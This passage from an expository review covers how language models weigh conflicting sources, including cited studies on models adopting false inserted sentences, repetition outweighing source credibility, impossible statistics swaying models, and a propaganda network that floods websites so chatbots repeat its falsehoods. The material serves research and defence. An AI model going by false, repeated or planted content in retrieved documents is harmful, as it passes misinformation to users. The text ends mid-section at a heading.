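Declared interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A restaurant association has a similar stake in the minimum wage. If it publishes a study that finds job losses, the model should discount the finding somewhat. If its study finds no losses, the finding deserves extra weight, because the association had a reason not to publish it.

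Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which expert to believe. Non-experts can check some of an expert's past claims because those claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. A model can likewise check economists' old unemployment forecasts against what happened, but it can't check their claims about what employment would have been without a minimum wage this way.

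How much weight a source deserves also depends on the field. One expert quoted in *GroundWork* (2026) gives a supreme court more weight than a lower court, while an immunologist quoted there doesn't treat papers as established evidence until they have passed peer review. A model that applied the same checklist to every field would misjudge sources in some of them.

Levy accepts Goldman's criteria but argues that applying them well takes expertise that non-experts lack. In practice, people use the criteria to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the wrong people on climate change can find dissenting scientists with credentials and accuse the other scientists of chasing grants. A model's starting trust comes from its training, so the objection applies to models too, especially where one side wrote most of the training text.

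### When to defer to a consensus

Levy still counts expert consensus as strong evidence, and for most questions a model has no better evidence. Deferring to experts is reasonable when they had ways of discovering that they were wrong and would have said so. Climate scientists, for example, could test whether the Sun was responsible for recent warming.

A consensus is weaker evidence when everyone in the field shares an interest that can bias them. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding. Counting how many researchers agree can't reveal this bias, because they all have it.

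Agreement is also weaker evidence when few people have tested the claim. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Something similar can happen in a profession. Most doctors once blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but their agreement was weak evidence against a bacterial cause because hardly any of them had looked for one.

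However, experts can rely on each other without being followers of a guru. Levy points out that science depends on trust between scientists. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly because other people have tested it, and climate contrarians exploit this kind of dependence when they dismiss a consensus as groupthink. According to Goldman, an expert who examines a colleague's reasons and looks for objections before agreeing adds evidence, because that expert might have caught a mistake.

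Finally, a consensus covers only the questions the experts study. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts make confident judgements outside their field. Epidemiologists can estimate how far closing schools would slow an infection, but other researchers study the effect on pupils' later earnings. Similarly, a model that defers to climate scientists on the cause of warming has no reason to defer to them on the best rate for a carbon tax.

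Economists have no consensus on whether a moderate minimum wage reduces employment. A model that defers to them should therefore not be very confident in either answer unless it has strong evidence of its own.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

In May 2024 a search engine's AI advised users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. The advice came from a forum joke and a satirical article. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) use this case to argue against any fixed rule for choosing between a document and a belief the model learned in training.

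Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If a share π of the documents are right, always following the document earns an average of

π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, a model that always follows the document averages 0.8 when 90 per cent of documents are right, but −0.4 when only 30 per cent are. A model that ignores the documents and relies on its own memory averages 0.2 if its memory is right 60 per cent of the time. Following the document is therefore better than relying on that memory only when more than 60 per cent of documents are right. A model reading a company's own holiday policy should lean towards the document, and a model reading an anonymous forum should lean much less. The size of the disagreement doesn't help the model choose, because it shows that one source is wrong without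 showing which.

Pham Van and Tran gave models the same questions with correct or altered background facts. They scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With one Qwen model, methods that tended to follow the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were correct, and between −57 and −74 when they were not. On questions the model could answer unaided, it gave the right answer only 8 per cent of the time after reading wrong facts. This rose to 67 per cent when the model first wrote notes on what it knew about those facts.

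Their full system attaches a probability to each note and combines the notes with an estimate of π. It beat the best existing method whatever the mix of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points. But the researchers gave it the true value of π, which a developer would have to estimate. The gains also vanished on questions the model couldn't answer correctly without the documents.

By default, recent models nearly always follow the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. When the models answered first and then saw the sentence as a new, conflicting source, the figures fell to about 85 and 84 per cent. Models kept their own answers more often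 for well-known subjects than for obscure ones.

These figures overstate how readily models accept false statements, because someone who pastes in a sentence and then asks a question may want an answer based on that sentence. When instructed to use their own knowledge, the models followed the false sentence 6 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

The way researchers write the false document also affects whether models follow it, and Jeripity Venkata uses this to reconcile two earlier studies. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that models ignored the document about 47 per cent of the time, while in 2024 Xie and colleagues found that models followed it about 96 per cent of the time. Longpre's team had swapped a wrong name into a passage that otherwise still fitted the right one, while Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer. A misleading article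 about the minimum wage would look more like the fluent passages.

### Which sources models prefer

Often the disagreement is between two documents. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had models of that time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, using pairs of real web passages that disagreed. The models mostly sided with the passage more relevant to the question. Adding a line that said the text was about that question made a passage noticeably more persuasive, while adding scientific references had no effect or a slightly negative one. The models were not shown the passages' sources, so they could not take them into account.

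Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source itself. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about a fictional person, building or event. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. A model therefore had no knowledge of its own to draw on. The researchers made 7,440 of these conflicts. They presented each one without sources, and again with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. Their measure was

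source preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources).

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without sources. The researchers then attribute A to a government agency and the other answer to a social media user, and the probability rises to 0.62. The model's preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The researchers showed each conflict in both orders so that a tendency to pick the first table would not distort the average.

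Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Overall, the models ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. All the models preferred a table with a source to one without, and tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

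Repetition reversed this ranking. The researchers showed the same table twice under one social media user's name and the conflicting table once under a government agency's name. Every model preferred the user's version, with an average shift of 30 points. Two copies under two different users' names produced a shift of 34 points. But when the table appeared once with both users named above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the agency's version. Two users supported the claim in both of the last two cases, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of supporters.

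A prompt that told models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, using a frozen copy of the original as its teacher. The penalty during training was

0.2 × D(without repetition) + 0.8 × D(with repetition),

where each D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the ones the teacher gives when nothing is repeated. The model thus learned to answer as though the second copy were not there. It trained on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and private individuals, and the researchers tested it on governments and social media users, along with a prompt about credibility.

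| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

This is a large improvement, and it carried over to kinds of source not in the training. But the training only rewarded the model for ignoring a second copy. It included no cases in which another source had checked the fact independently and deserved extra weight, so the model might learn to ignore real confirmation too.

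Ranking governments first is also debatable. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking is right in every context, and that private interests can capture institutions. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The Chinese government is both a source of evidence on the origin of Covid-19 and an interested party, so a general preference for governments would be a poor guide on that question.

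Models' preferences among real sources can be even stronger. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that these preferences sometimes completely overrode the content a model was reading, and that simple instructions often failed to remove them.

### Recognizing the better source without following it

A source's record is better evidence than its type, but a model might notice the record and still not use it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested for this with 13 models and 500 invented scenarios. In the central test, two sources contradict each other, for instance about where something is. One has been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The model says which source has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it accepts. The researchers then exchange the two records and leave everything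 else alone. If one source reports A and the other reports B,

history-swap effect = share of B answers when B's source has the better record − share of B answers when A's source has it.

A model that always follows the better record has an effect of 100 percentage points, and a model that ignores records has an effect of 0. Zhang and colleagues don't treat any particular effect as correct. But if A and B are equally likely at the start and the records are a fair guide to accuracy, the report from the source with the better record is 7/8 likely to be true, so a model that has to choose should accept it every time. Eight reports is a small sample, but allowing for that would not make the other source the better choice.

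The table shows results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Its last two columns come from similar tests that changed when an event happened or where its report appeared in the prompt. Effects are in percentage points, and the last column gives their absolute values.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of event time | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
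| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

All six models could almost always identify the source with the better record, but they differed greatly in whether they acted on it. Qwen3.5-27B ignored the records, but changed many of its answers depending on the order of the text, which is not evidence. A model can also use one kind of evidence well and neglect another. GPT-5.4 made little use of records but responded strongly (by 70.2 points) to whether the reports came from separate observations.

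Some models improved when the prompt made the evidence more prominent. Repeating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the history-swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B, across all 500 scenarios. Organizing the same facts into a record made no further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh them raised the effect to 64.4 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point with each of these changes. Zhang and colleagues tested the changes only on three Qwen models.

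*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed more recent information more consistently than they followed explicit statements about reliability. Preferring recent information makes sense for questions whose answers change, such as how many countries recognize same-sex marriage. It makes less sense for the effect of a minimum wage rise in 1992, because a newer study isn't necessarily better.

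### Statistics that can't be right

What a source reports can also show that it is unreliable. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps. They varied whether one source, an analyst, gave only a figure or added a sensible description of the method, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or no statistics.

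The impossible statistics came in three kinds:

- **Customer retention:** The analyst reported a rate of 75 per cent from a sample of 2,400 customers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. An ordinary calculation gives a width of about 3.5 points.
- **Marketing:** The analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test can't produce a value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.
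- **Public health:** The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between sewage samples and clinical cases, although the measurements are too noisy to allow more than about 0.75.

To measure the analyst's influence, the researchers used the index

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources).

The analyst's influence on the model's estimate is 0 if the model sides with the other sources and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one case, the other sources put retention at about 82 per cent and the analyst put it at 49 per cent. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious, yet it settled on 52 to 55 per cent, an influence of 0.8 to 0.9.

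When the analyst disagreed with the other three, adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased the analyst's influence. Adding impossible statistics produced an increase about 74 per cent as large. It should have produced no increase, and arguably a decrease, because someone who reports an impossible result has made a mistake or made something up.

However, the 74 per cent is an average over three subjects, and the models' ability to spot the flaws varied widely between them. When the researchers showed a model the analyst's claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, the models named the specific flaw at these rates:

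| Subject | Five other models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 100% |
| Marketing | 0–15% | 23% |
| Public health | 75–97% | 20% |

In marketing, the models mostly lacked the knowledge to detect the flaw. On customer retention they had the necessary knowledge, and some of them used it. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a separate measure, the analyst's share of all four sources' influence, was the same whether the analyst gave an impossible interval or no statistics. The clearest failure was in public health, where five of the six models usually found the flaw when they saw the claim alone, but the analyst had more influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one.

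Written reasoning didn't solve the problem. Among the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 12 to 29 per cent of the reasoning texts about customer retention questioned the impossible interval, and about half to three quarters of those still endorsed the analyst.

Pradhan and Goley then tried three warnings. A general instruction to evaluate sources critically had almost no effect. An instruction to verify the statistics made most models trust the analyst less, whether the statistics were valid or impossible. A checklist of the exact errors to look for had the same effect, though it increased the analyst's influence on some models. They call this blanket scepticism. One likely reason is that models asked to look for flaws find them everywhere. In the statistical reviews, all six models criticized every valid claim too.

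The table shows how the warnings changed the influence index for three of the models.

| Model | Told to verify: impossible | Told to verify: valid | Checklist: impossible | Checklist: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the instruction to verify with "blanket scepticism", but that description is too harsh for some of the other results. Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its trust in impossible statistics far more than its trust in valid ones, and GPT-5.4 did the same with the checklist. The checklist is not a practical defence, though, because it names the errors, and nobody knows in advance which errors a source will contain.

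The models did better when they saw one claim at a time, so it may help to have a model check each source separately before combining them. Pradhan and Goley did not test this. The check would have to require the model to identify a specific error and demonstrate it with a calculation, because a general request for criticism would produce complaints about every source.

Assistants that do long research tasks face the same danger on a larger scale. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that even limited exposure to misleading but credible-looking material could lead them to adopt false conclusions in their final reports.

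### From invented conflicts to real disputes

Nearly all of these experiments used invented facts, which helps isolate the effect of the source. If a model sides with a government report on the minimum wage, it may trust the government, find the report's argument convincing or already hold the same view. Schuster and colleagues could rule out the last two explanations because they had invented the people and events.

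But sources usually disagree for reasons other than misinformation. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collected real search results for 458 questions, and trained annotators worked out why the results differed. Only 5 cases involved misinformation. In 62, some results were out of date. In 115, the results were compatible but answered different versions of the question, and another 115 involved conflicting opinions or research findings. The researchers chose many of the questions because they were likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions are not typical. Still, a model that assumes every disagreement is between a reliable source and an unreliable one will often be wrong about the cause.

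Conflicts between opinions or research findings were also the hardest kind for models to handle. Cattan and colleagues wanted models to summarise such debates neutrally. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 36.2 per cent of the time, and it usually went wrong by presenting a single view or leaning heavily towards one. It succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time when it first had to identify the kind of conflict. A neutral summary would suit a question about the minimum wage but not one about the cause of global warming.

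The experiments also differ from real use because they force a model to answer A or B, even when the best answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Schuster and colleagues repeated their main test with the added option "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, although nothing in the tables could settle the question, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as the models had in the main test. So the forced choice did not create the preferences. But the researchers read the answers from the probabilities of single tokens, and models allowed to reason or write a full reply might behave differently.

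The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle the minimum wage literature. The kinds of mistake are more likely to carry over, since web pages repeat each other and weak studies can contain impressive statistics. Ranking source types would help little, because both sides include well-qualified economists who publish in good journals. The model would have to compare the studies themselves. Researchers could test whether it does by swapping authors, funders and publication dates between real studies and measuring how much its conclusion changes.

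## When do many reports amount to one?

Suppose a model searches for evidence on the minimum wage and finds twelve newspaper articles reporting job losses. The articles could justify a large change in credence if they describe twelve separate studies, but if they all describe the same study, they add almost nothing to it. Source dependence is the degree to which several reports share an origin and so share errors. Double counting is treating dependent reports as separate evidence. People double count, and so did the models that preferred a social media user's claim to a government agency's once the user's claim appeared twice.

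### What one more report is worth

Reports often depend on each other only in part. Three minimum wage studies may use the same employment survey but cover different states. A mistake in the survey affects all three, while an unusual year in one state affects only that state's study.

Suppose k reports estimate the same quantity. Their errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. Together the reports are worth

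k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. This follows from averaging them. If one report's error has variance σ², the average of all k has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, and dividing the first by the second gives the formula. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of such reports can be worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested a program that combined a language model's reports as if they were independent. The model read artificial documents and reported estimates from them. With one report, the program's range of likely values contained the true value 94 per cent of the time. With 32 reports from the same document, the range became so narrow that it contained the true value only 26 per cent of the time. The model's errors across readings of the same document had a correlation of about 0.72. By the formula,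 a thousand such readings are worth less than 1.4 independent ones, and none of them can correct a mistake in the document.

The formula is only approximate when reports are yes-or-no answers rather than estimates. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) worked out exact weights for a simple yes-or-no case in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Three reports pass on one source's view, each with some chance of misreporting it. Each report is right 65 per cent of the time. Dependence here means the correlation between one report being right and another being right. At a dependence of 0, the source is always right, so every error comes from the reporting. At 1, the source is right 65 per cent of the time and the reports copy it perfectly.

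One such report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If three agreeing reports are worth w independent ones, they multiply the odds by 1.86 to the power w. The table shows the result for someone who starts with a credence of 0.50.

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Worth by the approximate formula | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.74 |
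| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

At a dependence of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth as much.

### When counting each source once makes answers worse

Telling the model to count each source once is right for copies, but it would leave the credence at 0.65 in every row of the table, even where the reports justify 0.86.

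Shao and colleagues tested the instruction on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They used 2,976 cases, 744 at each of the four levels of dependence. Each case had three reports from each of two sources. The prompt included everything needed to calculate the correct answer, including how often reports were right, how strongly they depended on each other, and which source each report came from.

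The models answered every case under four conditions: with the reports in order of arrival, with the reports grouped by source, with an instruction to use only each source's earliest report, and with a note warning that copies add nothing but other reports from the same source may add something. The error was the squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one. The table shows how the instruction to use only each source's earliest report changed the average error. A positive number means the instruction made answers worse.

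| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.044 | +0.023 | +0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.030 | +0.007 | −0.010 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.014 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Average of all four | +0.026 | +0.013 | +0.003 | −0.008 |

Without the instruction, all but three of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were already within 0.001 of the correct probability. When given the instruction, both models followed it perfectly, and at a dependence of 0 this made them miss the correct probability by about 21 percentage points in a typical case. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted without the instruction, giving three perfect copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports, so the instruction helped it when dependence was high.

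GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem, staying too close to the starting probability. The instruction improved its answers at a dependence of 0, although the model gave the answer the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 cases. In 164 of those, that answer was the starting probability. A developer who checked only whether models followed the instruction would therefore have ranked its effects in the wrong order.

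The note did almost no harm but usually helped little, and grouping the reports by source had only a small effect on average. In the two main tests they had registered in advance, Shao and colleagues found that the models' weights responded to the stated dependence, mostly because of the two strongest models, and that grouping helped no more with copies than with independent reports. The table's results for individual models were not part of those tests.

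Real sources don't come with a stated level of dependence. In a smaller follow-up, the prompt described the dependence in words, without the exact figures. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. With the figures, both had done so in all 998. The follow-up ran at a different time, and partly through a different service, so the missing figures may not explain the whole drop.

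### Recognizing a shared origin and acting on it

A model can correctly identify two reports as sharing an origin and still count both. This can happen in medicine, where one clinical trial often leads to several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. When then offered a later analysis of the same trial and a report of a different trial, the model correctly picked out the independent trial in all ten attempts. But in separate conversations, it counted the later analysis as independent support in all five attempts. The same happened with trials of treatments for asthma and kidney disease.

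When GPT-5.5 was told to group the evidence by trial, it avoided this mistake on two further topics and still gave the independent trials credit. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, kept making the mistake every time. The tests covered only five medical topics, but the pattern resembles what Zhang and colleagues found with track records. Even GPT-6 Sol, which used those records perfectly, changed its choices by less than 1 percentage point depending on whether the reports came from independent evidence.

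Training can help. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on invented reports about things such as a valve's position. The prompt stated whether each report relayed an earlier one or added a new observation. Training on correct probabilities alone was not enough, since Qwen's answer still moved by an average of 1.01 in log-odds after eight relays of a single observation, enough to take a credence of 0.50 to about 0.73. Each relay quoted the model's own previous answer, much as a user might paste a chatbot's summary into a new question.

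The researchers then added further requirements to the training. The two most important were that the answer should stay the same when a report only relays old evidence, and that a new observation should move the answer by the same amount however many relays came before it. The movement after eight relays fell to 0.09, which would take a probability of 0.50 only to 0.52. Qwen's errors in responding to new observations also fell, by 41 per cent, which suggests it was not simply ignoring everything it read. Phi-4-mini improved by similar amounts. But both models are small, and the stated links between reports were always correct.

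### How a search tool packages the evidence

A search tool can cause double counting by splitting one document into several passages. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models 160 words from one source that supported one answer to a disputed question. The models received the words either as one record or as four, in the same order. Splitting the text raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the 160 words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

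Much of this came from the extra headings and labels around the additional records. Equalizing these shrank the effects to between 1 and 13 points, though they were still in the same direction in all 16 comparisons.

Other material gave less consistent results. Liu and colleagues wrote four texts in different styles from a single marketing brief for an invented product. Splitting the texts into separate records increased their influence on three models by 10 to 27 points but reduced it by 4 points on Mistral-7B. On Qwen3-8B, merging four independent sources reduced their influence by 41 points in one order and increased it by 50 in the reverse order. Grouping passages by origin still makes sense because it stops one report from counting as four, but a developer would have to test its effect on each model.

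### Copies in the news

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copying is in ordinary journalism. Of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles that could have matched. Most of the copies were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

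The researchers then showed models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6 per cent of them after one report and 71 per cent after three identical reports from different outlets. The figures for Phi-4 were 21 and 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 per cent after a single report, which left little room for repetition to raise the rate.

A note explaining that the three reports were reprints of one story made no clear difference to the first two models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, down from 76 per cent, but it also rejected every true claim. With just one report and no note, it accepted 64 per cent of the false claims. The note seems to have acted as a warning about the story instead of a correction to the number of sources.

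Removing copies before giving the reports to the model worked better. In a simulated news stream, showing one report from each group of copies lowered four models' acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, and their acceptance of truths by at most about 4 points. But this depends on software finding the copies. A program that compared wording caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. Comparing names, dates and figures caught 91 per cent of the articles that one model had reworded, but only 17 per cent of those in which journalists had added material to a shared source.

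### Coordinated falsehoods and deployed chatbots

Some publishers deliberately repeat a story across many sites. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, floods the internet with false stories for AI systems to pick up, according to The Decoder's article on an August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test that NPR, the American broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard in August 2026. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began its own trial in February 2026. The audit, the test and the trial used different methods.

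| | NewsGuard, 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | Full Fact, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | False claims about current news | 30 questions on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia | Online claims its reporters were about to check, many about images |
| Systems | Ten chatbots | Chatbots, AI search summaries and search engines | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok through developer access, including older models |
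| Main measure | Repeating the falsehood | Debunking the falsehood | Major errors |
| Result | 35% repeated | About three-quarters debunked | 39 errors in five months, with no total number of answers |

These figures do not show that the failure rate fell from 35 to 25 per cent. The 25 per cent may include milder failures, in which a chatbot neither debunked a falsehood nor repeated it. The claims and the set of systems also differed. The 2025 rates for individual chatbots ranged from 10 per cent for Claude to 56.67 per cent for Inflection's model. All the published values of these rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each chatbot was asked about 30 questions, so a single answer could change its rate by more than 3 percentage points.

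NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated falsehoods about twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, so some of the increase may come from chatbots answering questions they used to refuse.

NPR's comparison between kinds of tool is more reliable, because each kind got the same questions. Search engines left falsehoods unchallenged more often than chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries at the top of search results. The definition of failure even favoured search engines, which failed only if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. Google objected that such questions are rare and unlike normal use.

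None of these tests varied how many sites carried a falsehood, so they can't show whether the number of sites fooled the chatbots. In the 2025 audit, six of the ten chatbots repeated a Pravda story that the leader of Moldova's parliament, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. One retrieved page may have been enough, as one report usually was for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Correct answers can share a source too. Most of the models that Full Fact tested wrongly identified a fake picture of a Ryanair window as real, and all of them gave the correct answer after Full Fact published its article. If they all relied on that article, their agreement counts as one report.

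### When two models agree

When a second chatbot agrees with the first, its agreement is weaker evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

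Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed, so asking the best model from each of two companies gives less protection against error than one might expect.

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 4 per cent of questions, and an answer they agree on is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. If instead both are wrong on 12 per cent of questions and pick the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, an answer they agree on is wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Agreement helps less in the second case, but a shared answer is still more reliable than one model's answer alone, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

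Kim and colleagues used questions with known answers, which contested facts lack, and the models they tested are now old. Still, models trained on much the same text probably share its mistakes about the minimum wage too.

The same applies when a model agrees with text that another model wrote. A chatbot may check its view of the minimum wage by searching the web and find an article that supports that view. If another chatbot wrote the article from what it had learned in training, the agreement mainly shows that both models learned the same claim.

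### What a model would need to know

Reading the reports more carefully can't always reveal how many sources they have. Bara proves that identical reports can come from one observation or from several, and that the right credence differs between the two cases. Similar wording is also a poor guide. In one of Bara's experiments, a program estimated the number of sources by grouping similar reports. Its estimate changed by 1.4 on average when the reports presented their evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the true number of sources changed fourfold.

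A model therefore needs information about each report's provenance, meaning where it came from. Bara distinguishes several levels of this information. Knowing which reports share an origin makes it possible to spot double counting. Knowing how each report was made also shows whether it contains a new observation or only repeats an old one. Weighting the reports correctly also requires knowing how strongly their errors are related.

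For minimum wage studies, this would mean recording who collected the data, which places and years it covers, and how the researchers estimated what would have happened without the wage increase. The grouping also depends on the claim. Liu and colleagues point out that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another. For example, two newspapers might take their figure for job losses from the same study but each do their own interviews about working hours.

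Even with all this information, the model would have to estimate the correlation, and that estimate can greatly affect its credence. In the earlier example, five independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, raised a credence of 0.30 to 0.93. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula makes them worth about 1.7 independent studies, and the credence should rise to only about 0.58. If all five repeat one result, it should rise to only 0.46. A model that doesn't know how the studies are related can't justify 0.93, even if it understands each study perfectly.

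## When a user disagrees, should the model give way?

A user asks whether a moderate rise in the minimum wage eliminates jobs. The model answers that it eliminates few, and the user replies that this is wrong. The user is now one more source on the question, but the model usually can't check who the user is or how often they have been right.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers usually start with a simpler case, a disagreement between epistemic peers, who are equally well placed to judge the question. In an example from David Christensen (2007), two friends in a restaurant each work out every diner's share of the bill in their heads. They have seen the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. This view is called conciliationism, and it holds that you should move towards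 the opinion of a peer who disagrees with you.

Adam Elga (2007) made the view more precise. In his version, when you disagree with someone, your credence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before working on the question, to being the one who was right if the two of you disagreed. With a peer, that probability is one half. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If you and a friend each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and your errors are unrelated, your odds of being right start at 9 to 1. Your friend is nine times as likely to disagree with you if you are wrong as if you are right, so a disagreement lowers the odds to 1 to 1.

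Thomas Kelly defends the steadfast view, which holds that the original evidence can still determine what someone should believe after a disagreement. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3. Ann reads it correctly, and Ben misreads it as supporting 0.9. If they average their credences, both end up at 0.6, and Ann has moved away from what the evidence supports although she made no mistake. Kelly later allowed that the disagreement is itself some evidence, to be weighed with the rest.

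Conciliationists reply that Ann can't tell from her own perspective that she is the one who read the evidence correctly. Christensen therefore wants her to judge Ben's reliability without relying on the reasoning they disagree about. Otherwise she could dismiss anyone simply for disagreeing with her. But Christensen doesn't require her to take every answer seriously. If a friend's figure for one diner's share is larger than the whole bill, Ann can keep her own figure, because she knows that she isn't joking or drunk and can't be as sure about her friend.

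The dispute is hard to settle, partly because conciliationists must decide whether to be less confident in conciliationism itself, given that other philosophers reject it. The dispute matters less for models than one might expect, because most users are not a model's peers on most questions, and both camps agree that people's views deserve more weight when they are better placed to judge and less when they are worse placed.

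### Is the user as well placed as the model?

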